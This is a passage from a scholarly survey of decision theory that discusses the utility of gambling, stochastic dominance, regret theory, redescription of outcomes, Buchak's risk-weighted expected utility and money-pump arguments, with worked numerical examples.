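Economists had mentioned the utility of gambling for over a century, but Diecidue and colleagues found only three earlier papers that gave it a theory based on preferences. One difficulty is that the idea easily explains too much. Suppose an agent takes a sure outcome x over a lottery L whenever

W(x) ≥ W(L) − C(x, L)

where W is expected utility and C is the cost of gambling. If C can be any number for any pair, we can choose it to fit every possible pattern of preference, even a cyclical one.

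Their own model restricts the cost to depend only on the sure outcome. A certain outcome x is worth v(x), while a risky lottery is worth the expected value of a second function, u, over its prizes.

The gap v(x) − u(x) is the value that certainty adds to x, and it is negative for someone who enjoys risk. Diecidue and colleagues prove that preferences fit this model exactly when they are complete and transitive, satisfy a form of continuity, and satisfy independence among risky lotteries. The agent departs from expected utility only when one of the options is certain.

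That is enough to produce the Allais choices, without any appeal to regret. In their example, an agent with $10,000 in the bank values a certain gain of x dollars at ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), and values the same gain at 95% of that figure when it is a lottery prize. A certain $1 million is worth 4.62 to her. A lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing is worth 4.49, so she takes the certain million. But she values a 10% chance of $5 million at 0.59 and an 11% chance of $1 million at 0.48, so between those two she takes the chance at $5 million.

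The model can also describe people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets, if certainty adds value at low and moderate levels of wealth but risk adds value at high ones. It cannot explain departures from expected utility when both options are risky, some of which Kahneman and Tversky also found.

### Turning down a lottery that cannot do worse

One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. Choosing the dominated lottery looks like a plain mistake.

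If the amounts are small enough that each pound is worth one unit of utility, and certainty adds 2 units, then a certain £100 is worth 102 units. A lottery that pays £100 or £101 is worth at most 101, whatever the chances, so the agent chooses the certain £100 even though the lottery cannot pay less and may pay more.

A smaller bonus for certainty does not remove the problem. If certainty adds only 0.01, the sure £100 is worth 100.01 to her. A lottery that pays £101 with a one in a thousand chance and £100 otherwise is worth 100.001, so she still refuses it, even though it dominates the sure sum.

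The general proof works the same way. Let y be an outcome better than x, and consider a lottery that gives y with probability p and x otherwise. The lottery dominates x, so an agent who respects dominance must prefer it to x for every p above zero. As p shrinks, the lottery's value, p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x), approaches u(x). So v(x) cannot be greater than u(x), because otherwise the agent would prefer a certain x to the lottery once p was small enough. The same argument with an outcome worse than x shows that v(x) cannot be less than u(x), so the two functions must agree on every outcome that has something better and something worse. They may differ at the best and worst outcomes, but we can change v to match u there without changing any preference. So in this model an agent who respects stochastic dominance maximises ordinary expected utility and has no utility of gambling.

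Someone who enjoys risk violates dominance in the other direction. Diecidue and colleagues note that roulette players in casinos sometimes bet the same stake on both odd and even. Such a player gets her money back on every number except zero, when she loses both stakes, so she can never come out ahead. If gambling gives her 1 unit of pleasure and each stake is X pounds, the double bet is worth 1 − 2X/37, which is better than not playing as long as X is below £18.50.

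Dominance assumes that the agent ranks outcomes in the same order whether they are certain or risky, which may be false. Diecidue and colleagues cite a study by Bleichrodt and Pinto in which participants preferred death to severe impairment after a stroke when each was certain. But they preferred a 25% chance of the impairment to a 25% chance of death when the other 75% was a full recovery. For people with such preferences, there is no natural way to say which of two lotteries dominates the other.

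The proof also depends on a sudden jump between certainty and risk. It carries over to theories in which people give probabilities unequal weight, such as rank-dependent utility and the 1992 version of prospect theory, if we add a separate value for certainty. But an aversion to risk that shrinks gradually as the risk does can respect dominance. Suppose someone values a lottery at 60% of its average prize plus 40% of the average she would get if she drew twice and kept the worse result. An even chance of £100 or £101 is then worth 0.6 × 100.50 + 0.4 × 100.25 = £100.40, which is more than a certain £100. An even chance of £200 or nothing is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = £80, although it pays £100 on average. Improving any prize raises both averages, so she never chooses a dominated lottery.

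She still violates independence. She is indifferent between £80 for certain and the even chance of £200. Independence requires her to remain indifferent if she has only a 50% chance of receiving whichever she chooses. But a 50% chance of £80 is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32 to her, while a 25% chance of £200 is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 12.50 = 35. So a gradual taste for risk can be compatible with dominance, but the agent's preferences over money are still not those of an expected utility maximiser.

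Diecidue and colleagues defend the jump as a description of psychology, because people see a difference in kind between a sure thing and a risk, and even a tiny risk can stir up new emotions. They don't recommend it as a standard of rationality, although they allow that some practical burdens also arise with any risk, however small. If a sure sum is available right away but any lottery requires a contract, the agent who chooses a lottery has to deal with the contract. Someone may also take the sure sum so that she can settle her plans and stop thinking about the matter.

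### Giving up transitivity

The agent can respect dominance and still place extra value on certainty if she gives up transitivity instead. Bleichrodt and Schmidt worked out this alternative in 2002. Their agent first checks whether one option clearly dominates the other, and uses the separate values for certainty and risk only if neither does.

Suppose certainty again adds 2 units. Besides the sure £100, worth 102, there are two lotteries:

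- an even chance of £90 or £113, worth 101.5
- an even chance of £100 or £101, worth 100.5

She prefers the sure £100 to the first lottery, and the first lottery to the second. But she also prefers the second lottery to the sure £100, because she sees that it dominates. Her preferences form a cycle, which exposes her to a money pump.

This may well describe how people choose. Most of us would notice that a lottery over £100 and £101 cannot do worse than £100, and many recorded violations of dominance come from problems where the dominance is hard to see. The alternative is less attractive as a standard of rationality, because it avoids the apparent mistake of violating dominance by allowing intransitive preferences, which also seem mistaken. But Diecidue and colleagues point out that the economists Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that intransitive preferences can be reasonable.

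### The wait for the result

The economist Robin Pope traced the problem to the period between making a choice and learning its result, when people feel hope, fear and suspense. In the 1980s she argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms treat the length of this period as both zero and greater than zero. An agent who faces a one in two chance does not yet know the result, so the period must be longer than zero. But the utilities in the formula are the values of outcomes to someone who already knows she will get them, so the period must be zero.

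Pope mainly criticised the argument for Savage's sure-thing principle, which she thought gave expected utility theory most of its appeal as a standard of rationality. Under this principle, if someone would make the same choice on learning that an event will happen and on learning that it won't, she should make that choice without knowing. For example, a woman waiting for a medical result might wonder whether to book a holiday before it arrives. If she knew she was well, she would go to celebrate, and if she knew she was ill, she would go to rest. It doesn't follow that she should go without knowing, because she might spend the whole holiday worrying. The argument covers only the two situations in which the wait is over. Pope held that it would fail even if the wait were shortened to a moment, because any delay above zero still includes time spent not knowing.

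"Contradiction" is too strong a word for the axioms themselves. They are consistent with one another, because someone who ranks lotteries by the average amount of money they pay satisfies all of them, however long she has to wait. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also deliberately set aside preferences about timing and placed all events at one standard moment, preferably in the near future. Pope's argument is more convincing as an objection to applying the axioms to people who have to live through the wait, though this objection matters much less in practice if the wait is only a moment.

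In *Risk in a Simple Temporal Framework for Expected Utility Theory*, Pope and Selten (2009) developed the argument by describing each option with both a lottery and the time when the agent will learn the result. Learning early helps her plan. For example, a business owner who knows that a deal has paid off can promise to repay a loan. Learning late can be better for someone who has paid $2 for a one in a million chance of $1 million, because she may have paid mostly for the hope of winning.

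The extra detail restricts which lotteries are possible. Everything that happens to the agent before she learns the result must be the same for every prize, or she would learn something early. Suppose she could die in the first, second or third period. No lottery between dying in the first and dying in the third can keep her in suspense until the second, because whether she survives the first period reveals the result. Without such a lottery, we cannot use her choices to find where the utility of dying in the second period falls between the other two. Utilities of 0, 1 and 10 for the three lives fit her preferences as well as 0, 9 and 10 do.

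One way to include timing while keeping the expected utility formula is to let the value of each outcome O depend on the time t at which the news arrives:

value of the lottery = p₁·z(O₁, t) + p₂·z(O₂, t) + …

An earlier theory by the economists Kreps and Porteus takes this form in this setting. Pope and Selten object by considering a lottery that is almost certain to yield O₁. As the probability of O₁ approaches 1, the formula approaches z(O₁, t). But the timing of news that the agent already regards as virtually certain should hardly matter, so this limit should equal the value of having O₁ for certain. Then z(O₁, t) must be the same for every t. The same holds for the other outcomes, so the timing of the news makes no difference to the value of any lottery.

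This argument closely resembles the proof about dominance, since both shrink a risk until it almost disappears. Diecidue and colleagues keep expected utility among risky lotteries and accept a jump in value at certainty, while Pope and Selten reject the jump and give up the expected utility formula. For most feelings, Pope and Selten's choice is more plausible. If the bonus for certainty is 2 units, a one in a billion chance of an extra pound takes away as much of the agent's peace of mind as a coin toss for it would. A jump makes better sense for a burden such as signing a contract.

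Pope and Selten also describe a case in which both options are risky. Without treatment, a patient with a rare nerve disease has a 45% chance of going blind in 50 months, a 45% chance of completely losing his balance and a 10% chance of escaping both. Treatment removes the danger to his balance but raises the chance of blindness to 90%. Either way, he will learn which outcome he faces after 46 months. Suppose he considers loss of balance slightly less bad than blindness. Independence then requires him to refuse treatment, because refusing replaces a 45% chance of blindness with a 45% chance of something he considers less bad.

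He may reasonably accept treatment, because he would then know which disaster to prepare for and could learn Braille and get used to the idea of being blind. If blindness has a utility of −100 and loss of balance −98, the expected utility is −90 with treatment and −89.1 without it. Treatment is the better choice if not knowing which disaster to prepare for lowers the expected utility of no treatment by more than 0.9. The two-function model cannot represent this preference, because it assumes independence whenever both options are risky.

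The usual defence of independence imagines two steps. A first draw decides which lottery the agent faces, and whatever the result, she should want the better lottery. Pope and Selten reply that she would then learn the result of the first draw before the outcome of the lottery. The patient never gets that early news. If a first draw told him four years ahead whether the danger was blindness or loss of balance, he could prepare for it and would have much less reason to accept treatment.

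### Putting the unease into the outcome

A defender of expected utility can answer that these descriptions leave out part of what happens to the agent. When certainty adds 2 units, she does not compare a sure £100 with a lottery over the same £100 and a slightly larger sum. Her options are:

| Option | Possible outcomes | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | £100 with calm | 102 |
| Lottery | £100 with unease | 100 |
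| Lottery | £101 with unease | 101 |

Both outcomes of the lottery are now worse than the sure one, so the lottery no longer dominates and she is right to refuse it. The roulette player likewise compares "no loss, after an exciting game" with "no loss and no game". One utility function again covers both kinds of option, and the proof about dominance does not apply because the sure sum and the lottery share no outcome.

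The same reply works for the patient. "Blind after four years of practising Braille" is a different outcome from "blind after two years of practising Braille and two of learning to cope without balance". These descriptions need not seem contrived, since they concern what he does during the wait. Pope and Selten concede that the patient's case loses its force against theories that attach utility to emotional states, such as Caplin and Leahy's model of anxiety.

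They still object that such theories require preferences over impossible lotteries. Applying the axioms to the outcomes in the table means the agent must rank a lottery that gives either "£100 with calm" or "£101 with unease". She feels calm or uneasy before she hears the result, so her mood would have to depend on a result she does not yet know. Someone could arrange this by drawing in secret and slipping her a sedative if the result was £100. But if she knew this, she could infer from her calm that she had won £100, and would no longer be waiting to find out. She has to know what a lottery involves to choose it, so this lottery is more problematic than a hypothetical choice about unusual prizes. Jeffrey's theory avoids this difficulty.

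The unease may also depend on the odds. If a coin toss worries her more than a one in a hundred chance, a full description of an outcome must include the odds, as in "£101, after the worry of an even chance". No lottery could give her that outcome with a probability of 30%, because she would not have faced an even chance. Each such outcome can occur under only one set of odds, so she could hardly ever face the lotteries needed to test the independence axiom.

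Anyone who puts unease into the outcome also concedes von Neumann and Morgenstern's point about preferences over money alone. No utility function for money gives this agent's ranking of money lotteries, which violates both independence and dominance. Someone who holds a ticket for an even chance of £100 or £101 values it at 100.5 and a certain £99 at 101. A dealer can therefore buy the ticket from her for £99 and make at least £1 whatever happens. She gets peace of mind in return, and may think it well worth the money.

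The concession also affects how we measure utility. We set the traveller's utility for Bangkok at 0.75, on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, by comparing a sure trip there with a lottery. But if 0.1 of that came from knowing where she was going, Bangkok's utility as a lottery prize is only 0.65. Using 0.75, we would expect her to prefer an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam (0.375) to a 35% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise (0.35). In fact she would value the first at 0.325 and choose the second. Diecidue and colleagues recommend finding u from comparisons between risky lotteries, and only then using a sure outcome to find how much utility certainty adds.

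## The case that such a utility function is empty unless restricted

Broome wanted descriptions of outcomes to include regret and fairness, but he saw that there is no natural point at which to stop adding detail. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he made his case using transitivity, which hardly anyone wants to give up, so his argument doesn't depend on doubts about independence.

### Maurice's holidays

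Broome's character Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences go in a circle, but he can explain each of them. Mountains frighten him, so he would rather go to Rome. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay home than go to Rome. But staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, and he minds that more than the fear. Turning down the mountains for Rome doesn't bother him, because he thinks of it as cultured.

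Maurice's preferences are transitive rather than circular if "staying home" counts as two outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. From best to worst, he ranks staying home after turning down Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying home after turning down mountaineering.

Many sensible everyday choices look inconsistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) cites an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest picks one of two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes a small apple over a big one to be polite. These choices form a cycle, but the guest's politeness explains it.

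Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives an example that is harder to justify. Herb is choosing shares, and his only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen but likes buying it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive, just as Maurice's are.

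The argument also works without feelings if we split every option by the alternative the agent turned down. Options A, B and C then become six outcomes, such as "A instead of B" and "A instead of C". The agent can face only three choices, one for each pair of options, and each outcome appears in only one of them. Transitivity constrains only preferences that share an outcome, so it cannot rule out any way of making the three choices.

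It still constrains some preferences, but only ones the agent can't act on. Maurice can't choose between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down mountaineering, because whichever he chose, he would be turning down the other way of staying home rather than Rome or mountaineering. Broome calls the preferences that an agent could act on "practical". He objects that unlimited splitting of outcomes lets practical preferences follow any pattern.

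This is a serious problem for a view that many decision theorists take from David Hume. On this view, no preference is irrational by itself, however odd or self-destructive, and an agent is irrational only if its preferences are inconsistent with each other. But if any set of practical preferences can be made consistent, no such set is irrational on this view.

The philosopher Schwarz, who wrote *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, accepts that any behaviour can satisfy expected utility theory, since an agent might have no goal except to behave that way. He thinks this is as it should be. The theory can still rule out a combination of behaviour and desires. Herb says he cares only about the return, and a Fiat share pays the same whichever share he turned down. If he is right about what he wants, he has no grounds for counting the Fiat share as two different outcomes, and his preferences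 are incoherent. But we can conclude this only if we have a way of knowing what he wants that doesn't rely on his choices.

### Which differences may count

Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Another version of the rule lets people split outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between the parts unless there is a justifier. If the alternative on offer makes no difference to how good a Fiat share is, Herb has to be indifferent between his two Fiat outcomes, and his preferences are circular again. Maurice's preferences are not circular if it really is cowardly to stay home after refusing to go mountaineering, because the cowardice makes staying home a worse outcome.

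One objection to restricting the utility function is that decision theory was supposed to be neutral about what people want, yet the restriction requires judging that cowardice matters and that the name of a rejected company doesn't. Broome agrees that such judgements are needed, and thinks a follower of Hume who refuses to make them must accept that rationality doesn't constrain practical preferences at all.

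Filipović doubts that the judgements can be made without circular reasoning. Building on an example by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, he changes Maurice's reason for not staying home. In this version, Maurice would spend the evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly is a justifier if it makes the outcome worse. But Filipović argues that to know whether it does, we first have to know whether Maurice can rationally treat the two evenings at home as different. And if feeling silly does count as a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred would not.

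Broome could reply that feeling silly is unpleasant and so makes the evening worse. That is reasonable, but the same reasoning supports Herb. If he really feels sick whenever he holds Fiat shares that he chose over Volkswagen, then holding them is worse for him. The restriction would exclude invented feelings but allow almost any real one. To exclude Herb's real feeling too, Broome would have to say that people have no reason to avoid some suffering, which is much harder to believe than that Herb has made a mistake about shares.

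Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, tried to keep Hume's neutrality by asking about preferences the agent can't act on. We ask Maurice whether he would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. If he would, he cares about what he turned down and his choices are rational. If he failed to notice that his preferences go in a circle, or noticed but didn't care, his choices are irrational.

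Mamou objects with a character called Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying home, and she loves cities, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But being in Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick, so she prefers staying home to Rome. Her case requires splitting Rome into separate outcomes, so she fails a test about staying home even though her preferences seem reasonable. The test could cover every comparison, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Three options produce six split outcomes and fifteen pairs, of which only three can come up in practice. Ten options produce 4,005 pairs, of which 3,960 are hypothetical.

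Mamou leaves the description to the agent instead. Savage required a decision problem to include every aspect that is relevant to the person, and Mamou takes this to mean that the theory starts from an accurate description of what the agent cares about, whether or not she ought to care about it. Broome's worry arises when someone can redescribe the outcomes after each choice, but on Mamou's view there is already a fact about how Maurice sees his options. This seems the best answer for a person checking her own decisions, since she usually knows whether cowardice matters to her. It doesn't help an observer who can see only her choices, and it gives no grounds for criticizing Herb if he sincerely cares which share he turned down.

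Filipović rejects all three proposals. He prefers to keep the outcomes coarse, so that "staying home" remains a single outcome, and to require transitivity in some areas of life but not in others. Herb would then be irrational, because transitivity is a sensible rule for investing, but Maurice could rationally have circular preferences about his holidays. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also argues that transitivity constrains rational people only in some cases. But it is hard to decide which cases those are without judging which reasons are good. The value judgement that Filipović removes from the outcomes may therefore return when he decides where the axiom applies.

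### Regret without redescription

The economists Loomes and Sugden had already worked out a theory that keeps the outcomes plain and accepts some circles. In *Regret Theory* (1982), an outcome x has a basic value c(x), which is how much the agent would enjoy it if it simply came to her without a choice. When she chooses and gets x, but would have got y from the other option, her enjoyment is

m(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

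R is zero when the two are equally good, negative when she has something to regret, and zero or positive when she has something to be glad about. Suppose option A gives aⱼ in state j and option B gives bⱼ. She chooses A over B if the average of m(aⱼ, bⱼ), weighted by the probabilities of the states, is higher than the average of m(bⱼ, aⱼ). An equivalent rule is to choose A if

p₁·Q(c(a₁) − c(b₁)) + p₂·Q(c(a₂) − c(b₂)) + … > 0

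where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

Here is how a circle can arise. Three tickets are equally likely, and the options pay as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| B | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Let each £10 have a basic value of 1. Suppose that regret at missing £10 lowers the agent's enjoyment by 1, that regret at missing £20 lowers it by 4, and that she takes no extra pleasure in having chosen well. If she takes A over B, she misses £10 on the first two tickets, and her enjoyment averages (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 4/3. If she takes B over A, she misses £20 on the third ticket, and her enjoyment averages (2 + 3 − 3)/3 = 2/3. So she prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to A.

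The three options are identical as lotteries, since each gives an equal chance of £10, £20 or £30. She ranks them because she cares which prizes fall on the same ticket. She would still choose A over B if we added £1 to every prize in B, even though B would then stochastically dominate A.

Regret theory gives up transitivity but still rules out many patterns of choice. Assuming that large regrets hurt disproportionately more than small ones, it allows the cycle of preferences in the table but not the reverse cycle. It treats each ticket separately, so a ticket that pays the same under both options doesn't affect the comparison. It can therefore explain the Allais choices when each lottery has its own draw, but not when the lotteries share a set of numbered tickets and the agent compares them ticket by ticket. Unrestricted redescription of the outcomes could accommodate any of these patterns.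 So a theory that gives up an axiom can still make sharper predictions than one that keeps every axiom but doesn't restrict how outcomes are described.

### Buchak's third attitude

Someone who feels no regret and cares only about money might still make the Allais choices, because she gives more weight to the worse possibilities than expected utility theory allows. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends her earlier claim that such a person can be rational, and that redescribing the outcomes cannot make her an expected utility maximiser without raising other problems.

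Buchak poses a dilemma for redescription. If an outcome can include the whole lottery that it came from, "£100 from this lottery" occurs nowhere else. Suppose a lottery has two such outcomes, each with a probability of one half, and the agent values the lottery at 4. The outcomes' utilities could be 4 and 4, 0 and 8, or −100 and 108. Even the probabilities could be different, since we can adjust the utilities to compensate. We would therefore know almost nothing about the agent's utilities or beliefs. But if the outcomes are coarse enough to avoid this, no assignment of utilities fits some preferences that Buchak thinks reasonable.

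She therefore adds an attitude to risk alongside utility and credence. Her rule puts the outcomes in order from worst to best. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in turn, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, which is the same as ordinary expected utility if r(p) = p. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak agrees that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preference but denies that it is necessary.

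One of Buchak's characters, Rhoda, squares the probabilities, so r(p) = p². Suppose a gamble gives her a 30% chance of an outcome worth 3, a 30% chance of one worth 5 and a 40% chance of one worth 6. She is certain to get at least 3. She has a 70% chance of getting at least 2 more, and a 40% chance of a further 1:

REU = 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14

The gamble's expected utility is 4.8. Rhoda's figure is also the average she would get if she drew twice and kept the worse result. Like the earlier agent whose caution fades gradually, she never chooses a dominated lottery.

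Pettigrew (2016), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, answers that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. His method starts with Rhoda's total and works backwards. The worst outcome contributes (1 − 0.7²) × 3 = 1.53 to the 4.14. Divide this by the outcome's probability of 0.3, and its new utility is 5.1. The same method gives 5.5 for the middle outcome and 2.4 for the best one. The ordinary average of the new utilities is

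0.3 × 5.1 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 4.14

Rhoda now maximises expected utility, provided that each outcome includes the gamble it belongs to. Buchak had considered a similar method but rejected it because it gave conflicting answers when two outcomes were equally good. Either could be ranked first, and each outcome's new utility depended on its rank. Pettigrew avoids this by pooling outcomes of equal utility, and Buchak accepts that his assignment of utilities is consistent.

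But the new utilities are strange. The best outcome has the lowest figure, although Rhoda would rather have it for certain than either of the others. We should also be able to subtract 3 from all the original utilities without changing anything, because the zero point is arbitrary. The table shows what happens when we do:

| | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
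| Pettigrew's utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Original utility minus 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Pettigrew's utility after subtracting 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The gamble's best outcome was previously worse than its worst outcome, but is now better. If there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks these outcomes, Pettigrew's utilities don't represent it. Buchak calls these utilities a "muddle" of how much Rhoda values things and how she feels about risk.

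This criticism seems right if the new figures are meant to describe Rhoda's mind. When an agent says a gamble makes her uneasy, "£100 with unease" describes something she could recognise and dislike. Pettigrew's 2.4 doesn't correspond to anything Rhoda would recognise; it only makes the sum come out right. Someone who thinks utilities only summarise preferences between acts can accept this, but then can't use utilities to explain why Rhoda is cautious.

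Pettigrew's further argument, which he also discusses in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), is that people who violate expected utility theory have preferences that don't match their best estimates of what their acts are worth. Suppose a bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a bet on tails does the reverse. Rhoda values each bet at ½² × 100 = 25, while an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. Rhoda's squared errors then add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250 and the maximiser's to 50² + 50² = 5,000, so Rhoda's estimates are worse in either case.

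Buchak replies that the value Rhoda puts on a bet measures how well the bet serves her aims, given how she weighs good and bad possibilities against each other. It is not an estimate of what the bet will pay. The sum of squared errors treats an error about a win just like an error about a loss, which Rhoda rejects. Buchak concedes that a drawback of her theory is that we can no longer think of an agent as choosing by accurate estimates. Pettigrew's argument shows that 50 is the better estimate, but not that Rhoda has to choose by estimates.

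Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, asks whether Rhoda's kind of caution can count as a failure to pursue her own ends. Separability is the requirement that what happens in each state of the world contributes independently to the value of an option. Independence and Savage's sure-thing principle are both versions of it. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. This desire doesn't settle whether it should give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that yields 100 or nothing, since the certain 40 and the toss are both reasonable ways of getting cookies. Giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would be foolish, but Thoma sees no reason to require one attitude to risk outside such extreme cases.

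A defender of expected utility might say that the Cookie Monster must also care about how likely its cookies were. Thoma thinks this claim needs independent support, especially if the Cookie Monster denies it. She also warns against treating a liking for particular kinds of lottery as an end in itself. If someone values certainty as a basic end, they may rationally choose a sure outcome over a gamble that is better in every state, and then no general rule about risk holds, not even dominance. Thoma therefore wants limits on how far anyone may redescribe outcomes, though she doesn't say what the limits should be.

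### Paying to go in a circle

Money pumps seem to offer a way out of these arguments, because losing money looks like a plain fact. Suppose a diner has an onion pizza. He prefers pineapple to onion, mushroom to pineapple and onion to mushroom, and he pays the waiter £1 for each swap. After three swaps, he has an onion pizza again and £3 less.

The diner may enjoy making the waiter run. If so, he bought three trips to the kitchen for £1 each, and he would have been disappointed to be left alone with his first pizza. We can say he lost £3 for nothing only if we assume that "onion pizza" and "onion pizza after three trips by the waiter" are the same outcome for him, and redescription calls that assumption into question.

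The same thing happens if a travel agent tries to use Maurice as a money pump. Maurice has planned to stay home. The agent offers him a mountaineering trip for a small fee, and he accepts so as not to be a coward. He pays another fee to go to Rome instead. The agent then offers to let him cancel Rome and stay home for a third fee. If he would now think of himself as someone who turned down Rome, he pays, and gets to stay home without feeling like a coward. If he would still think of himself as someone who avoided the mountains, he refuses and goes to Rome. Either way, he doesn't end up with something he considers worse than what he started with.

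The paper *Rational choice* proposes a more general test. If someone's choices in a series of decisions could lead her to an outcome, she should also be willing to choose that outcome directly from all those the series could produce. The diner would probably not choose "onion pizza, £3 poorer" from a menu that also offered "onion pizza", so he would fail the test unless the menu also listed the waiter's trips. The paper claims that its test places weak but genuine constraints on an agent's choices among ends, but we need to know what the ends are before we can apply it.

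If we know what an agent cares about, and it pays to go in a circle without gaining any of those things, something is wrong with its preferences. But we cannot infer from the payments alone that the agent is incoherent. Nor can we infer that an agent who avoids losses by its own standards will have a simple utility function for money or pizza, because it may also care about the waiter's trips. The money pump argument is strongest where the goals are already fixed, as they are for someone managing a pension fund for people who want only the money.

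Rhoda's preferences are transitive, so no circle of swaps can trap her. But people who violate separability can face a different kind of sure loss when they make decisions over time. Thoma describes Frieda, who makes the Allais choices. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets. If it is one of the first 89, Frieda gets nothing. If it is one of the other 11, she learns only that, and then chooses between $1 million for certain and a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. At the start she would rather commit to the gamble, but she knows that if she reaches the choice, she will want the certain million. She therefore pays a small fee to bind herself to the gamble. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up poorer by the fee than if she had gambled without paying it.

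The philosopher Rachael Briggs raised a similar objection to Buchak's theory. Briggs describes a case in which Rhoda turns down useful information and a bonus for accepting it, because she knows the information would lead her to choose differently later. Buchak answers that the verdict on Rhoda depends on what an agent is. If Rhoda's later self is like another person, the better course was never open to her earlier self, just as two people may get a poor joint result without either being irrational. If she is a single agent over time, she can make a plan and stick to it.

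Thoma finds the first part of this answer unconvincing, because the better course is unavailable only if the agent insists on following whatever preference she has later. She agrees that Frieda has made a mistake by paying the fee. But Frieda could avoid it without adopting separable preferences, by refusing to pay and then taking the gamble, even though she would prefer the certain million by then. If her ends concern only outcomes, acting against a preference between lotteries needn't be irrational. If certain kinds of lottery are also ends for her, the fee may buy her something she values. Either way, the threat of a sure loss doesn't require her to maximise expected utility.

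### Measuring feelings without looking at choices

If the diner says he enjoys making the waiter run, we can ask him how much, or watch his face. We could then check a redescription that mentions a feeling, which would make Broome's worry less serious. Psychologists have tried to measure feelings about gambles in this way.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, reported two experiments in which people rated how they felt about the results of gambles for money. The researchers varied the prize, the other prize that the person might have won, and the odds. A given sum pleased people less if the prize they had missed was better, and unexpected results affected them more strongly than expected ones. Leaving out the step that turns a feeling into a rating, their formula for the feeling about getting A when the other possible result was B is

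feeling about A = u(A) + d(u(A) − u(B)) × (1 − s(A))

The function d gives the effect of comparing the two results, and s(A) is how likely A seemed. For example, suppose each pound is worth 1 unit and the comparison adds or subtracts half the difference. Winning £10 instead of nothing feels like 10 + 5 × 0.9 = 14.5 if the chance of winning was one in ten, but only 10 + 5 × 0.1 = 10.5 if it was nine in ten. Winning £10 when there was an even chance of winning £50 instead feels like 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0.

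Mellers and colleagues also found that they could describe people's choices as picking the gamble that would feel better on average. *Emotion-Based Choice* (Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov, 1999) develops this into a theory of choice. People in their studies chose between gambles and rated their feelings about the results. Some also learned what the rejected gamble would have paid, so the researchers could study regret about the choice as well as disappointment with the result.

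These measures make some redescriptions testable. The earlier account of the Allais choices needed regret to lower utility by more than 36 units, on a scale where £2,500 had a utility of 100. If someone expected to feel only mildly annoyed at missing out on a guaranteed win, that account of her choices would look false, even if the axioms allowed it. The formula also has to use the same function d for every gamble, so a researcher can't invent a new feeling to explain each awkward choice.

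Someone can have intense feelings about winning and losing and still choose as if she had none. Take an even chance of 100 units or nothing, with comparisons again adding or subtracting half the difference between the result and the expected 50. Winning feels like 125 and losing feels like −25, so the average is still 50. The feelings cancel at any odds because the rarer result has the stronger effect. They change her choices only if winning adds a different fraction of the difference than losing subtracts. If disappointment subtracts nine tenths of the difference instead of half, losing feels like −45 and the gamble's average falls to 40.

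However, a rating measures only a feeling, and someone who wins £2,500 may want it for her rent and feel no great elation. To compare her regret with the value of the money, we need an exchange rate between feelings and everything else she cares about. We usually find one by seeing what she would give up to avoid the feeling, which means relying on her choices again. Her ratings are still useful, because one exchange rate has to fit many different choices, but they cannot by themselves show how much her regret matters to her.

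Ratings also cannot separate reasonable feelings from unreasonable ones. They might show that Herb does feel dreadful about holding Fiat instead of Volkswagen. His redescription would then be accurate, and we would need a judgement like Broome's to conclude that he ought not to feel that way. Maurice might feel no shame on his sofa and still think that he had been a coward and that it mattered. A shame rating of zero would not be evidence against splitting his outcome, because he objects to the cowardice itself.

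## Utility from hope, dread and other feelings about the future

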